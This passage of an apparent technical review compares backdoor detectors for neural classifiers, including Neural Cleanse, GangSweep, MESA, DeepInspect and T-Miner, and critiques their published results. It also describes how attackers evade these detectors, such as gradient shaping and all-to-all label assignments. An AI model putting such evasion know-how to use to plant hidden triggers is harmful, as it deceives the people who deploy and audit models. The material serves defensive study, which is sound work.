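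False alarms are a more serious problem than the extra time, because clean networks also have pairs of classes that are easy to confuse. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues found a pattern covering 39 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image that made a normally trained network label 83% of aeroplanes as dogs. When Xiang and colleagues applied an ordinary outlier test to the masks for all pairs of classes, it flagged all ten of their clean models. Their own detector, UMD, therefore also checks whether a trigger recovered for one pair works on other pairs, as an attacker's shared trigger should.

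### Several triggers for one label

Neural Cleanse can also identify a target label correctly and still miss most of its triggers. It returns one mask per label. If triggers $T_1,\dots,T_K$ all lead to label $t$, any of them would be a valid answer, and the smallest limits the size of the mask:

$$\delta_t \le \min_k |T_k|$$

Adding another trigger for the same label can lower this limit but cannot raise it, so redundant triggers don't make the label harder to flag, at least if the search works well. The redundant triggers survive because the search settles on one working pattern and doesn't look for others.

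Wang, Yao and colleagues backdoored a GTSRB model with nine white-square triggers, placed at the corners, edges and centre of the image, all with the same target label. Each had an ASR above 90%. One run of Neural Cleanse found only one trigger and repaired the model against it. After three rounds of searching and repairing, all nine had an ASR below 5%.

Three rounds can recover at most three patterns for one label, so some of the repairs must have disabled squares that the search never returned. This side effect is plausible for nine squares that differ only in position. A warp, a photo filter and a checkerboard have much less in common, so repairing one may do little to the others. A mask and a fixed pattern also describe a warp badly, because the pixels a warp changes differ from image to image.

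The defender should therefore repeat the search after each repair, even if the first recovered trigger no longer works. The final search still cannot prove that the model is clean, because the model may contain a trigger that the search cannot find.

### Four detectors on ten-trigger models

Li and colleagues tested four detectors on their ten-trigger CIFAR-10 networks: Neural Cleanse, UMD, MM-BD and RNP-U. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) needs no clean images. For each label, it searches for the input, however unnatural, that gives that label the largest lead over all the others, and it flags the model if one label's lead is unusually large. RNP-U builds on *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023). It makes the model unlearn its normal task on clean images, after which a backdoored model tends to give the target label to everything. MM-BD and RNP-U both look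 for one label that stands out, although neither reconstructs a small trigger.

The results are in AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if three backdoored models score 5, 3 and 1.5, and two clean models score 2 and 1, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it measures how well a detector ranks models but not whether an index of 2 is a good threshold.

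All four detectors performed well when the ten triggers shared one target label, but AUROC was nearly 50% lower for all-to-all models and 40% lower for all-to-random ones. On all-to-all models, that drop would leave a detector that started near 100% little better than guessing. RNP-U, which several of the same researchers had developed, was consistently the best detector. None of the four could identify the target labels in the all-to-all or all-to-random models.

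Li and colleagues also calculated the mask size for each label in a ResNet-18 network. Under both kinds of labelling, the sizes varied with no clear pattern. They attribute this to every label having a backdoor. That is true of the all-to-all model, which makes it an odd test of whether a method can identify the target labels. The all-to-random model probably had one random label per trigger, so some labels would be used more than once and others not at all. On average, about 6.5 of the ten labels would be targets, which is still enough to spoil a comparison with the median.

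Whether the detectors fail seems to depend much more on how the attacker assigns labels than on the number of triggers. The all-to-one models in these experiments also had all ten triggers, and detection worked well on them. Xiang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed on all-to-all models with only one trigger. Li and colleagues tested only models with all ten triggers, so their experiments do not show that having many triggers defeats the detectors. They could have separated the two effects by also testing the detectors on all-to-all models with a single trigger.

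UMD's poor result is the hardest to explain, because Xiang and colleagues designed it for all-to-all backdoors. It detected 95% of their single-trigger all-to-all models on CIFAR-10. All ten triggers in Li and colleagues' all-to-all model follow the same next-class rule, so a trigger recovered for one pair of classes should still work on the others. Perhaps, for many of the pairs, UMD recovered ordinary weaknesses in the model instead of planted triggers.

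Reese and colleagues write in the TrojAI report that trigger inversion can struggle when several triggers share a target label. This can be true despite the good all-to-one results, because flagging a model requires only one working pattern, while recovering all the planted triggers is much harder. Reese and colleagues also list triggers that are large, inconsistent or similar to natural features as difficult cases. More than half of the TrojAI datasets suited trigger inversion, so its strong results there may not hold against attackers who choose triggers to evade it.

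### When the search itself fails

The outlier test can only be as good as the masks it receives. Tao and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse often returns a larger mask than necessary. It adjusts the mask and the pattern together, and because the two are multiplied, the search can get stuck at a solution that no small step improves. In one normally trained ImageNet model, Neural Cleanse needed to change about 27,000 pixels to turn loggerhead turtles into kangaroos, and its pattern worked on only 28% of new images. Tao and colleagues' method, the Pixel detector mentioned earlier, adjusts the pixels directly without a mask. It changed 822 pixels and succeeded 70% of the time. (GangSweep, which the next section compares with Neural Cleanse, trains a network to generate the masks.)

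An attacker can also make the planted trigger harder to find. In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues first investigated why trigger inversion works by measuring how much noise a trigger can tolerate before the model stops giving the target label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse tended to do better against triggers that tolerated more noise, and this tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in its AUROC. A tolerant trigger is easy to find because many similar patterns also work, and once the search reaches one of them, the gradient leads it to a good solution.

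A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose a search starts outside the region of working patterns with probability $p$, enters it at each step with probability $q$, and never leaves it. The probability that it has succeeded after $n$ steps is

$$1-p\,(1-q)^n$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.01$, the search succeeds within 100 steps 67% of the time. A narrower region raises $p$ and lowers $q$. With $p=0.99$ and $q=0.001$, the success rate falls to 10%. Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument about a one-dimensional search, but the formula in their theorem gives a negative probability after enough steps, so their experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

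Gradient shaping narrows this region by changing the training data. Besides the usual poisoned images, the attacker adds images whose trigger contains random noise and gives them their correct labels. The network learns to respond to the exact trigger and to ignore rough copies of it, so its output changes sharply around the trigger. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on BadNets backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks, using Neural Cleanse, Pixel and two other detectors based on trigger inversion, TABOR and K-Arm:

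| Detector | AUROC, ordinary BadNets | AUROC, with gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% |
| K-Arm | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Pixel | 91.8% | 80.2% |

Neural Cleanse's AUROC stayed at around 55% even when it took much smaller steps. Gradient shaping also made the patterns that the detectors recovered less related to the planted trigger. When Zhu and colleagues retrained an ordinary BadNets model to ignore the pattern TABOR had found, the planted trigger's ASR changed by 97.5 percentage points. With gradient shaping, it changed by only 1.5 points. Many of the recovered patterns also worked on clean models, which suggests that they exploited natural weaknesses.

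Zhu and colleagues conclude that gradient shaping defeats all known detectors of this kind. That conclusion is too strong, because Pixel still had an AUROC of 80.2% on these models, although it did worse against some other attacks. A more effective search can evidently recover part of what gradient shaping hides.

If a trigger is so sensitive that it tolerates less noise than the model's ordinary predictions do, a defender can disable the backdoor by adding a little noise to every input, without affecting normal use. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by keeping their triggers more tolerant of noise than the ordinary task. This need for tolerance limits how narrow an attacker can make the target of the search.

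## GangSweep: reconstructing triggers with a generative network

Neural Cleanse returns one pattern per label, so a defender who suspects several triggers has to repair the model and search again. *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) tries to recover all of a label's triggers in one search. It trains a second neural network, the generator, to produce a mask for each input image, whereas Neural Cleanse adjusts the pixels of a single mask.

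Besides spare triggers and successive attackers, Zhu and colleagues considered an attacker who splits a large trigger into small pieces that people are less likely to notice.

### One generator for each label

GangSweep takes its name from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In an ordinary GAN, a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images resemble the real data. GangSweep replaces the discriminator with the suspect model, freezes that model's weights, and trains only the generator.

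This makes GangSweep a GAN only in a loose sense. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), which Zhu and colleagues cite, uses a separate discriminator alongside the model under attack so that the altered images look natural. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues had already trained a generator to attack a frozen classifier without using a discriminator. Adding a discriminator's loss made their results worse.

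To test label $t$, the defender gives the generator $G$ a clean image $x$, adds the resulting mask $G(x)$ to the image, and runs the sum through the suspect model $f$. The first part of the loss is the lead that the strongest other label has over $t$:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f(x+G(x))_i-f(x+G(x))_t,\;k\Big)$$

Zhu and colleagues set $k$ to 0. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the target label 0.2, the loss is 0.5. If another mask raises the target to 0.45 and lowers "cat" to 0.40, the loss is zero, and increasing the target's lead further does not reduce it.

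The second part of the loss keeps the mask small:

$$L_{\text{pert}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert G(x)\rVert_2$$

The generator minimises $L=L_{\text{pert}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}$. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 2 and then depends on which part is larger:

$$\alpha=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 & \text{if } L_{\text{pert}}>L_{\text{adv}}\\ 2 & \text{if } L_{\text{pert}}<L_{\text{adv}}\end{cases}$$

So training concentrates on forcing the label when the mask is small but doesn't work, and on shrinking the mask once it does.

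This only works if the two parts are on similar scales, and the published formulas do not quite ensure that. Zhu and colleagues describe $L_{\text{adv}}$ as a difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. A white four-by-four square in the dark corner of an MNIST digit changes 16 pixels by 1 each, so its $L_{\text{pert}}$ is 4. Even with $\alpha$ at 2, the total loss for drawing nothing would be at most 2, less than the loss for drawing the trigger. The experiments presumably used the model's raw scores instead of probabilities, or a mask size averaged over the pixels.

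The defender trains a separate generator for each label, which takes fewer than 15 passes over the images. In one MNIST network, the trigger was a triangle in the corner and the target label was 8. The generator for 8 produced almost the same triangle on a 2 and on a 6. The generator for 0, a label without a backdoor, produced very different masks on the two digits.

### Why a generator might find two triggers

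Zhu and colleagues compared the masks from GangSweep and Neural Cleanse on models with different triggers. When the trigger was a single square in the bottom-right corner, both methods found it, although Neural Cleanse put it slightly out of place. When the trigger was a square in each bottom corner, GangSweep reconstructed both squares and Neural Cleanse reconstructed only the right one. In another model, the attacker put a square in one randomly chosen bottom corner of each poisoned image. GangSweep again reconstructed both squares, while Neural Cleanse returned a pattern in a completely different place.

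The model with randomly placed squares is the clearest case of several triggers, because each square had to work alone. In the other two-square model, the squares seem to have appeared together during training, which would make them more like one trigger in two pieces.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the data manifold. Most possible grids of pixels look like noise, and researchers picture the small, structured set of real images as a thin surface, or manifold, among them. Zhu and colleagues argue that training on poisoned images makes the trigger part of this surface around the target class. A direct search through pixels can leave the surface and settle on noise that happens to produce the target class. A generator compresses each image into an internal description before producing a mask, so its masks should stay close to the surface and show everything the attacker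 added.

The GangSweep paper also plotted how the loss changes around each method's solution. The plots for Neural Cleanse had a wide, flat bottom, where the search can stop at any point because it has no slope to follow. The lowest point was more distinct in the plots for GangSweep.

This account is an interpretation that the experiments barely test. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how close the masks lie to the manifold. The loss plots are hard to compare because one method adjusts a mask's pixels and the other adjusts a generator's weights. GangSweep's loss also has the weakness they see in Neural Cleanse, since with $k=0$ the term $L_{\text{adv}}$ becomes flat once the target label has the highest score.

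Zhu and colleagues also compared the generator with three standard methods for making adversarial examples, using a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a three-by-three white square. For two pictures of cars, the standard methods produced unrelated noise, while the generator produced two similar masks that resembled the square. But the standard methods work on one image at a time, so nothing forces them to produce similar patterns for different images. Zhu and colleagues also limited the size of these patterns to 0.1. Spread over the 27 colour values of the square, that allows a change of about 2% of the brightness range, which is far too faint to draw a white square on most pictures. Neural Cleanse searches for one mask that works on all images and has no such limit, so we can learn little about it from this comparison.

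The way each method measures size may offer a simpler explanation. Neural Cleanse adds up the mask values (the $L_1$ norm), while GangSweep takes the square root of the sum of their squares (the $L_2$ norm). For white four-by-four squares on a dark greyscale background, the two measures give:

| Mask | $L_1$ size | $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|
| One square at full strength | 16 | 4.0 |
| Two squares at full strength | 32 | 5.7 |
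| Two squares at half strength | 16 | 2.8 |
| Four squares at quarter strength | 16 | 2.0 |

The network might add up the evidence from different corners, so that two half-strength squares activate the backdoor as well as one full square. Neural Cleanse's penalty would then be the same for both masks, and which one it finds would be a matter of chance. GangSweep's $L_2$ penalty would be clearly lower for the mask with two squares. In that case, Neural Cleanse might also find both squares with an $L_2$ penalty, without needing a generator. Swapping the penalties between the two methods would test this, but Zhu and colleagues report no such experiment.

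They also suggest that triggers consist of low-frequency patterns, meaning gradual changes across the image, whereas adversarial examples depend more on high-frequency detail. Later evidence suggests otherwise for many triggers. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found severe high-frequency traces in many existing attacks and detected 98.50% of the triggers by looking for those traces. A white square can be expected to leave such traces because its sharp edges are high-frequency detail.

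### From masks to a verdict

A generator will produce some mask for every label, so GangSweep still has to decide which masks come from a backdoor. It first measures persistence, the probability that a mask drawn for one image also works on another image of the same class. If $x_c$ is the image for which the generator drew the mask, persistence is

$$P_{x}\big(f(x+G(x_c))=t\big)$$

where $f$ now stands for the label the model gives. If persistence is below 90% for every label, GangSweep declares the model clean and stops.

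High persistence does not prove that anyone planted a trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern from a CIFAR-10 model that looked like an aeroplane and made the model classify images as "airplane". It also reports that such patterns can work almost perfectly for classes nobody poisoned. Poursaeed and colleagues found similar patterns for an ImageNet classifier with no planted backdoor. A single pattern made the classifier give a chosen label to 52.0% of images, averaged over ten labels, and to 74.1% for "soccer ball". These patterns changed each pixel by at most 10 of its 255 brightness levels. GangSweep sets no such limit on its masks, so some unpoisoned labels could well pass the 90% threshold.

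The persistence test also limits which triggers GangSweep can detect. Because the generator makes a separate mask for each image, it might learn to reproduce the patterns of Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack. But those patterns rarely work on images other than the ones they were made for, so the persistence test would reject them. Zhu and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind.

If at least one label passes, GangSweep looks at the scores that the model computes just before turning them into probabilities. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the list of scores for image $x$, and $x'$ for the same image with its mask. GangSweep calculates the shift variance $V$ and the shift distance $D$:

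$$V=\operatorname{var}\big(\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\big),\qquad D=\max\varphi(x')-\max\varphi(x)$$

The shift distance $D$ measures how much the highest score changes when the mask is added. Suppose a clean image scores 12 for its true label. If a mask based on a real trigger gives the target label a score of 30, $D$ is 18. For an ordinary label, the generator's training doesn't favour raising the score further once that label ranks first, so the label might win with a score of only 8, and $D$ would be −4. Zhu and colleagues plotted the distances for a clean GTSRB network, and all were negative. They expect a real trigger to have a large $D$ and a small $V$, because it should push different images towards the target in much the same way.

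The large distance may come from overfitting. Wang, Xiang and colleagues, who developed the MM-BD detector, point out that the same trigger appears in every poisoned image, whereas the natural features of a class vary widely. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target label's score and lowers the others.

They illustrate the size of the effect with a linear model. Let $g_i$ be the score for label $i$, and suppose training has put the right answer ahead by at least $\tau$ on every training image. For a clean image $x$ of class $s$, and for the same image with trigger $v$ and target label $t$, this means

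$$g_s(x)-g_t(x)\ge\tau,\qquad g_t(x+v)-g_s(x+v)\ge\tau$$

In a linear model without constant terms, the score of $x+v$ is the score of $x$ plus the score of $v$. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives

$$g_t(v)-g_s(v)\ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the true label's lead and then create an equal lead for the target. MM-BD measures the gap between the two highest scores, which differs from shift distance, but the overfitting should increase both.

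Wang, Xiang and colleagues add that a badly unbalanced training set can cause similar overfitting in a clean model. That could matter for GTSRB, whose classes are very unequal in size. A natural feature that looks nearly the same in every image of a class can also act like a backdoor, and they know of no general way to distinguish such a feature from a real backdoor.

GangSweep converts $V$ and $D$ into outlier scores $Z_V$ and $Z_D$, using a signed version of the median-based formula from Neural Cleanse. It flags a label if their average, the anomaly index, exceeds 2:

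$$AI=\frac{Z_V+Z_D}{2}$$

The published formula omits a sign reversal for $Z_V$. Triggers are expected to have low variance, but a variance below the median makes $Z_V$ negative and so lowers the index. With $Z_D=6$ and $Z_V=-3$, the average is 1.5, too low to flag the label. Reversing the sign of $Z_V$ raises the average to 4.5. Zhu and colleagues presumably did this in their experiments.

### What the detector found

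The main tests covered five datasets. The MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 models had BadNets backdoors with a white square as the trigger. A face-recognition model covering 2,622 people had a backdoor from the trojaning attack. A model trained on ten ImageNet classes had a Hidden Trigger backdoor. This attack leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, and in this test the backdoor worked on only one source class.

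Zhu and colleagues averaged ten runs for each dataset and report an anomaly index above 2 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. They do not say how many of the runs succeeded, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Their chart also omits the face model. That model had 2,622 test images, or about one per person, so the defender would rarely have had the two images of the same person that the persistence test requires.

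Another experiment broke the result down by measure for models with one, two and four triggers. The labels that each measure flagged are in brackets:

| Model | Triggers | Target label | Passed persistence | Shift distance | Shift variance | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.1 (1, 7) | 1.37 (none) | 4.39 (1) |
| GTSRB | 2 | 37 | 37 | 7.47 (37) | 2.09 (38) | 3.63 (37) |
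| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 4.37 (4) | 1.48 (none) | 2.27 (4) |

The anomaly index identified the right label in all three models, but shift variance seems to have contributed very little. On its own, it flagged no label in two models and the wrong label in the third. If the distance scores in the table belong to the target labels, the averages imply variance scores of only 0.68, −0.21 and 0.17 for those labels.

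The anomaly index averages the distance and variance scores, so a variance score close to zero roughly halves a large distance score. A threshold of 2 on the index is then similar to a threshold of 4 on distance alone, which may be why the average no longer flagged label 7 in the ImageNet model. The persistence and distance tests would have been enough here, since the target was the only label that passed both in each of the three models.

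The anomaly index falls as the number of triggers rises, and with four triggers it is only slightly above the threshold. But the experiment used a different dataset for each number of triggers, so it does not show whether the extra triggers caused the fall. Planting one, two and four triggers in otherwise identical models would test this.

The triggers in each model also shared one target label. If every label had its own trigger, all of them could pass the persistence test without any standing out from the median, and GangSweep would then classify the model as clean. So many persistent labels, or large positive distances for all of them, could still make a defender suspicious, but the published algorithm does not use either as a warning. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later planted two triggers with different target labels in MNIST models, and GangSweep found a smaller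 share of the infected labels than Neural Cleanse did.

GangSweep had a clearer advantage with large and faint triggers. Zhu and colleagues used the Firefox browser's logo as the trigger in GTSRB models, first as a patch of increasing size and then as an overlay on the whole image. A higher transparency value means a fainter overlay. The numbers are anomaly indices:

| Trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse |
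|---|---|---|
| 4×4 patch | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| 8×8 patch | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| 12×12 patch | 8.47 | 1.8 |
| 16×16 patch | 2.55 | 1.6 |
| Overlay, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| Overlay, transparency 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 |
| Overlay, transparency 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 |
| Overlay, transparency 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 |

GangSweep identified the target label in all eight models, while Neural Cleanse missed the two largest patches and the two faintest overlays. This is probably because GangSweep's index, unlike Neural Cleanse's, does not depend directly on mask size.

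Neural Cleanse may be somewhat better than this comparison suggests. Wang, Yao and colleagues had used it to detect white squares of up to 14×14 pixels on the same dataset, so its limit depends on more than trigger size. Zhu and colleagues write that it succeeded only at a transparency of 0.1, but their results show that it also found the right label at 0.2, with one false alarm. GangSweep barely detected the faintest overlay, with an index of 2.10.

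GangSweep took 913 seconds to scan a CIFAR-10 model on a laptop graphics card, compared with 653 for Neural Cleanse. On the face model, GangSweep was 8.3 times faster. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they used the quicker version of Neural Cleanse, which stops most of its searches early.

Zhu and colleagues also present GangSweep as removing the need for training data, but this is less of an advantage over Neural Cleanse than it seems, because Wang, Yao and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse works about as well with test images. GangSweep may also need many images. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments list 10,000 test images each, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how well a generator learns from the few hundred that many defenders have.

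### Retraining the model on the masks

After finding a target label, the defender repairs the model much as in Neural Cleanse, by retraining it for three epochs on unaltered images and correctly labelled images that carry the generator's masks. For the three smaller datasets, the masked and unaltered images each amounted to about 10% of the validation set.

| Dataset | Accuracy, never poisoned | Accuracy, backdoored | Accuracy, repaired | ASR before | ASR after |
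|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 0.24% |
| GTSRB | 97.5% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 82.5% | 91.4% | 99.0% | 0.44% |
| Faces | 74.0% | 70.8% | 80.6% | 97.1% | 5.60% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 96.6% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 9.60% |

The attack success rate fell sharply in every model, but the accuracy figures are puzzling. The repaired CIFAR-10 model was 7.9 points more accurate than an unpoisoned model, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain why. Testing the model on images it had seen during the repair would not account for the gain. If the repair used 1,000 of the 10,000 test images and the model learned every one, accuracy would rise only from 82.5% to about 84.3%.

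GangSweep's masks don't explain the gain either, because the same model reached 91.1% after a repair with Neural Cleanse. The original network may have been poorly trained. Its 83.5% accuracy is low for a ResNet-18, and Li and colleagues' version reached 90.66% even with ten triggers. Further training could improve a poorly trained network, but a gain of almost nine points from so few images would still be surprising.

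Training that changes a model enough to produce this gain might weaken a backdoor even without masks. Zhu and colleagues could have checked this by retraining the same models on clean images alone. Wang, Yao and colleagues had run that check on their own models for Neural Cleanse. Retraining on clean images left the ASR above 93% in their BadNets models but lowered it to 10.91% and 0% in two face models made with the trojaning attack. Going by these results, GangSweep's masks were probably responsible for most of the improvement in the MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 models, but retraining alone might explain much of the improvement in the face model.

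Another weakness of the face and ImageNet results is that the models may have been repaired and tested on the same images. Zhu and colleagues used their entire validation sets for repair (2,622 and 1,000 images), and they list the same numbers of test images. If the validation and test images were the same, the results would overstate both the repaired models' accuracy and their resistance to the trigger.

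The test most relevant to multi-trigger backdoors used four CIFAR-10 models with white four-by-four squares as triggers. One model had a single square, one had squares in both bottom corners, one had squares in all four corners, and one had a square placed at random in either bottom corner. GangSweep reduced the ASR to below 1% in all four models. Neural Cleanse recovered only some of the squares, or none, and removed the backdoors less effectively.

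Zhu and colleagues also tested attacks in which randomly selected images had been shrunk and padded or flipped left to right. Flipping has much the same effect as placing the square at random in either bottom corner. After the repair, the ASR was:

| Attack | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary square | 0.44% | 7.80% |
| With shrinking | 1.60% | 18.8% |
| With flipping | 0.60% | 74.9% |

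The result for flipping is the strongest evidence for GangSweep, but Neural Cleanse appears to have had only one round of searching and repair. Three rounds disabled all nine squares in the GTSRB model of Wang, Yao and colleagues, and with as many here, Neural Cleanse might have come much closer to GangSweep. It might also have kept failing, because the pattern it found for the randomly placed square was unrelated to the trigger, and a repair based on such a pattern may not help the next search.

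As in that GTSRB model, repairing the model against one white square may also weaken the others, so a low final ASR does not prove that the generator recovered every square. White squares also suit GangSweep's masks. According to the description of the method, GangSweep adds mask values between 0 and 1 to the image, so a mask can only make pixels brighter. It can draw a white square, but not a dark patch on a light background. Zhu and colleagues did not test a model that combined very different kinds of trigger.

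## Other detectors built for many possible triggers

GangSweep's generator produces a mask for a particular image. Two earlier detectors, from 2019, instead used generators that turn random noise into candidate triggers, which the defender can try on any image. T-Miner applied a similar idea to text in 2021. Isolate Trigger, from 2025, searches for a trigger without choosing a label first.

### MESA: learning a whole range of triggers

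In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a single three-by-three trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and ran a trigger search repeatedly from different random starting points. The recovered patterns formed a continuous range, and many had a higher ASR than the planted trigger. A repair based on one of them might leave the planted trigger working, so they designed the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA) to learn the whole range.

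An ordinary generative network learns from examples, but the defender has no examples of working triggers and can only test candidates on the model. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the model gives the target label to images carrying candidate trigger $x$. MESA sets a threshold $\beta$ and trains a generator $G$, which turns noise $z$ into triggers, to minimise

$$L=\max\big(0,\;\beta-F(G(z))\big)-\alpha\,\hat I$$

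With $\beta=0.8$, a trigger that scores 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, while one that scores 0.8 or more adds nothing. The term $\hat I$ estimates how varied the generator's triggers are, so the loss is lowest when the generator spreads its output over all the patterns that pass the threshold. The weight $\alpha$ balances this variety against the triggers' scores. At $\alpha=0$ the generator produced only a few patterns, and at $\alpha=10$ its output spread so widely that many of the triggers failed.

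(The derivation behind $\hat I$ is shaky. It treats the entropy of the trigger, once the noise is known, as zero. That is true for discrete values, but for continuous pixel values it is minus infinity. The tests of $\alpha$ are better evidence that the term works.)

The "staircase" comes from using several thresholds. Suppose there are ten thresholds, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each with its own generator. A trigger that scores 0.85 passes the first eight, so eight of the ten generators should produce it. Adding up the generators' outputs with suitable weights gives 8/10, close to the true score. Qiao and colleagues used only three thresholds, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

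The defender needs the model's weights, a set of clean images and the approximate size of the trigger. MESA runs once for each label and flags any label for which it finds effective triggers. It then trains generators at several thresholds for each flagged label, and retrains the model on correctly labelled images, about 1% of which carry generated triggers.

Qiao and colleagues used black-and-white three-by-three patterns in their main experiment. There are 512 of these, but only 51 if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. They planted each of the 51 in its own CIFAR-10 network and gave the defender 8,000 images. The generated triggers had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target label and below 5.8% for every other label, so the target was easy to identify.

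After the repair, the planted trigger's ASR was below 9.1% in all 51 networks at every threshold tested. The best threshold, 0.9, gave an average of 3.4% and a worst case of 5.9%, but finding it this way requires the planted trigger, which a real defender would not have. Retraining on the planted trigger gave 2.4%. Retraining on a single recovered pattern worked about as well for some triggers but left an ASR of over 51% in the worst case.

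Each network in the MESA experiments had only one planted trigger, and MESA recovered variants of it. The experiments therefore don't establish that MESA works effectively with multiple triggers, although Guo and colleagues write in their survey that it does. In the most relevant case, the planted trigger was a checkerboard. The network also responded to the inverted checkerboard, and MESA found both, along with some patterns in between.

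Two unrelated triggers might have no working patterns between them, and the loss then does little to make the generator cover both. Doubling the range of patterns raises the entropy by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With $\alpha=0.1$ this lowers the loss by about 0.07, while a pattern that doesn't work adds 0.8 at a threshold of 0.8. So covering the second trigger would lower the loss overall only if fewer than roughly 9% of the generator's outputs fell between the two triggers. Two triggers of different sizes would be even harder to cover, because MESA searches at one fixed size.

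### DeepInspect: one generator for all labels

In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) considered a defender who has no clean images. The defender first uses model inversion to reconstruct substitute images from the model, as the trojaning attack does.

DeepInspect then trains one generator $G(z,t)$ that receives the label $t$ as well as the noise $z$, so it can produce triggers for every label. Its loss has three parts:

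$$L=L_{\text{trigger}}+\gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}}+\gamma_2\max\big(0,\;\lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1-\tau\big)$$

The first part is small when the model gives label $t$ to the substitute images with the trigger added. The middle part is supposed to keep the altered images realistic, but it is hard to see how it could, since the suspect model takes the place of the discriminator and has no output for "real" or "fake". The last part penalises triggers larger than a limit $\tau$. Finally, DeepInspect flags any label whose trigger is unusually small compared with those of the other labels, using a one-sided version of the median test from Neural Cleanse.

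Chen and colleagues call this a black-box method because the defender needs only the model's confidence scores, the input size and the number of classes. But training a generator by gradient descent requires the gradient of the model's output, and they don't explain how someone without the weights would get it. A defender who has downloaded the model can compute it directly.

DeepInspect flagged all five backdoored models in its tests, which had between 10 and 2,622 labels, and none of the matching clean models. Retraining on the substitute images, some with generated triggers, cut the attack success rate from at least 97% to between 7.4% and 9.7%. Clean accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point.

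DeepInspect also detected square triggers of every size tested on GTSRB, while Neural Cleanse missed three of the sizes. However, Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the substitute images, which puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage. When they gave DeepInspect clean images, the two methods performed about equally well. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that DeepInspect seems worse at detection than Neural Cleanse, and attributes this to the lack of training data.

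Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on an attack with one trigger and several target labels, but not on a model with several distinct triggers. For each poisoned MNIST image, the attacker picked a label at random from a set of three, five or seven digits. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five target labels but not with seven, while Neural Cleanse missed it in all three cases. A test that looks for labels far from the median can be expected to fail when seven of the ten labels are targets.

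DeepInspect's shared generator saves time when there are many labels. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster than DeepInspect with 10 labels and 1.2 times faster with 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 and 9.7 times faster with 2,622. In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), who include some of the DeepInspect researchers, write that DeepInspect's running time rises significantly for large models. Their replacement method describes a trigger by a few properties, such as shape, colour and position, and assumes a single target label.

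In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently reimplemented DeepInspect for a public test platform with eight attacks. They describe each attack in terms of one trigger and one target class, so the platform would need more attacks to test DeepInspect on models with several triggers.

### T-Miner: trigger phrases in text

A search for triggers in a text classifier cannot change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel in an image. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to change a few words in a text so that the classifier moves it from one class to another. The texts are random strings of words from the classifier's vocabulary, so the defender needs the model's weights but no real text.

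T-Miner's training loss favors rewritten text that stays close to the original, receives the target label, and adds similar words from one sentence to the next. This last aim is the opposite of MESA's, which rewards variety because the patterns that pass its threshold should all belong to the backdoor. Text offers many ordinary ways to change a sentence's class, so T-Miner looks for words that work in every sentence.

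T-Miner collects the added words as candidate phrases. Because the network can narrowly miss a trigger word, T-Miner also tries the five most likely alternatives for each word. It keeps the phrases that change the class of at least 60% of the random sentences. Clean classifiers have such phrases too, so T-Miner then compares each phrase's internal representation with those of 1,000 random phrases that get the same label. It flags the model if any candidate lies far from all the clusters of representations. Because T-Miner compares phrases rather than labels, it does not require most labels to be clean.

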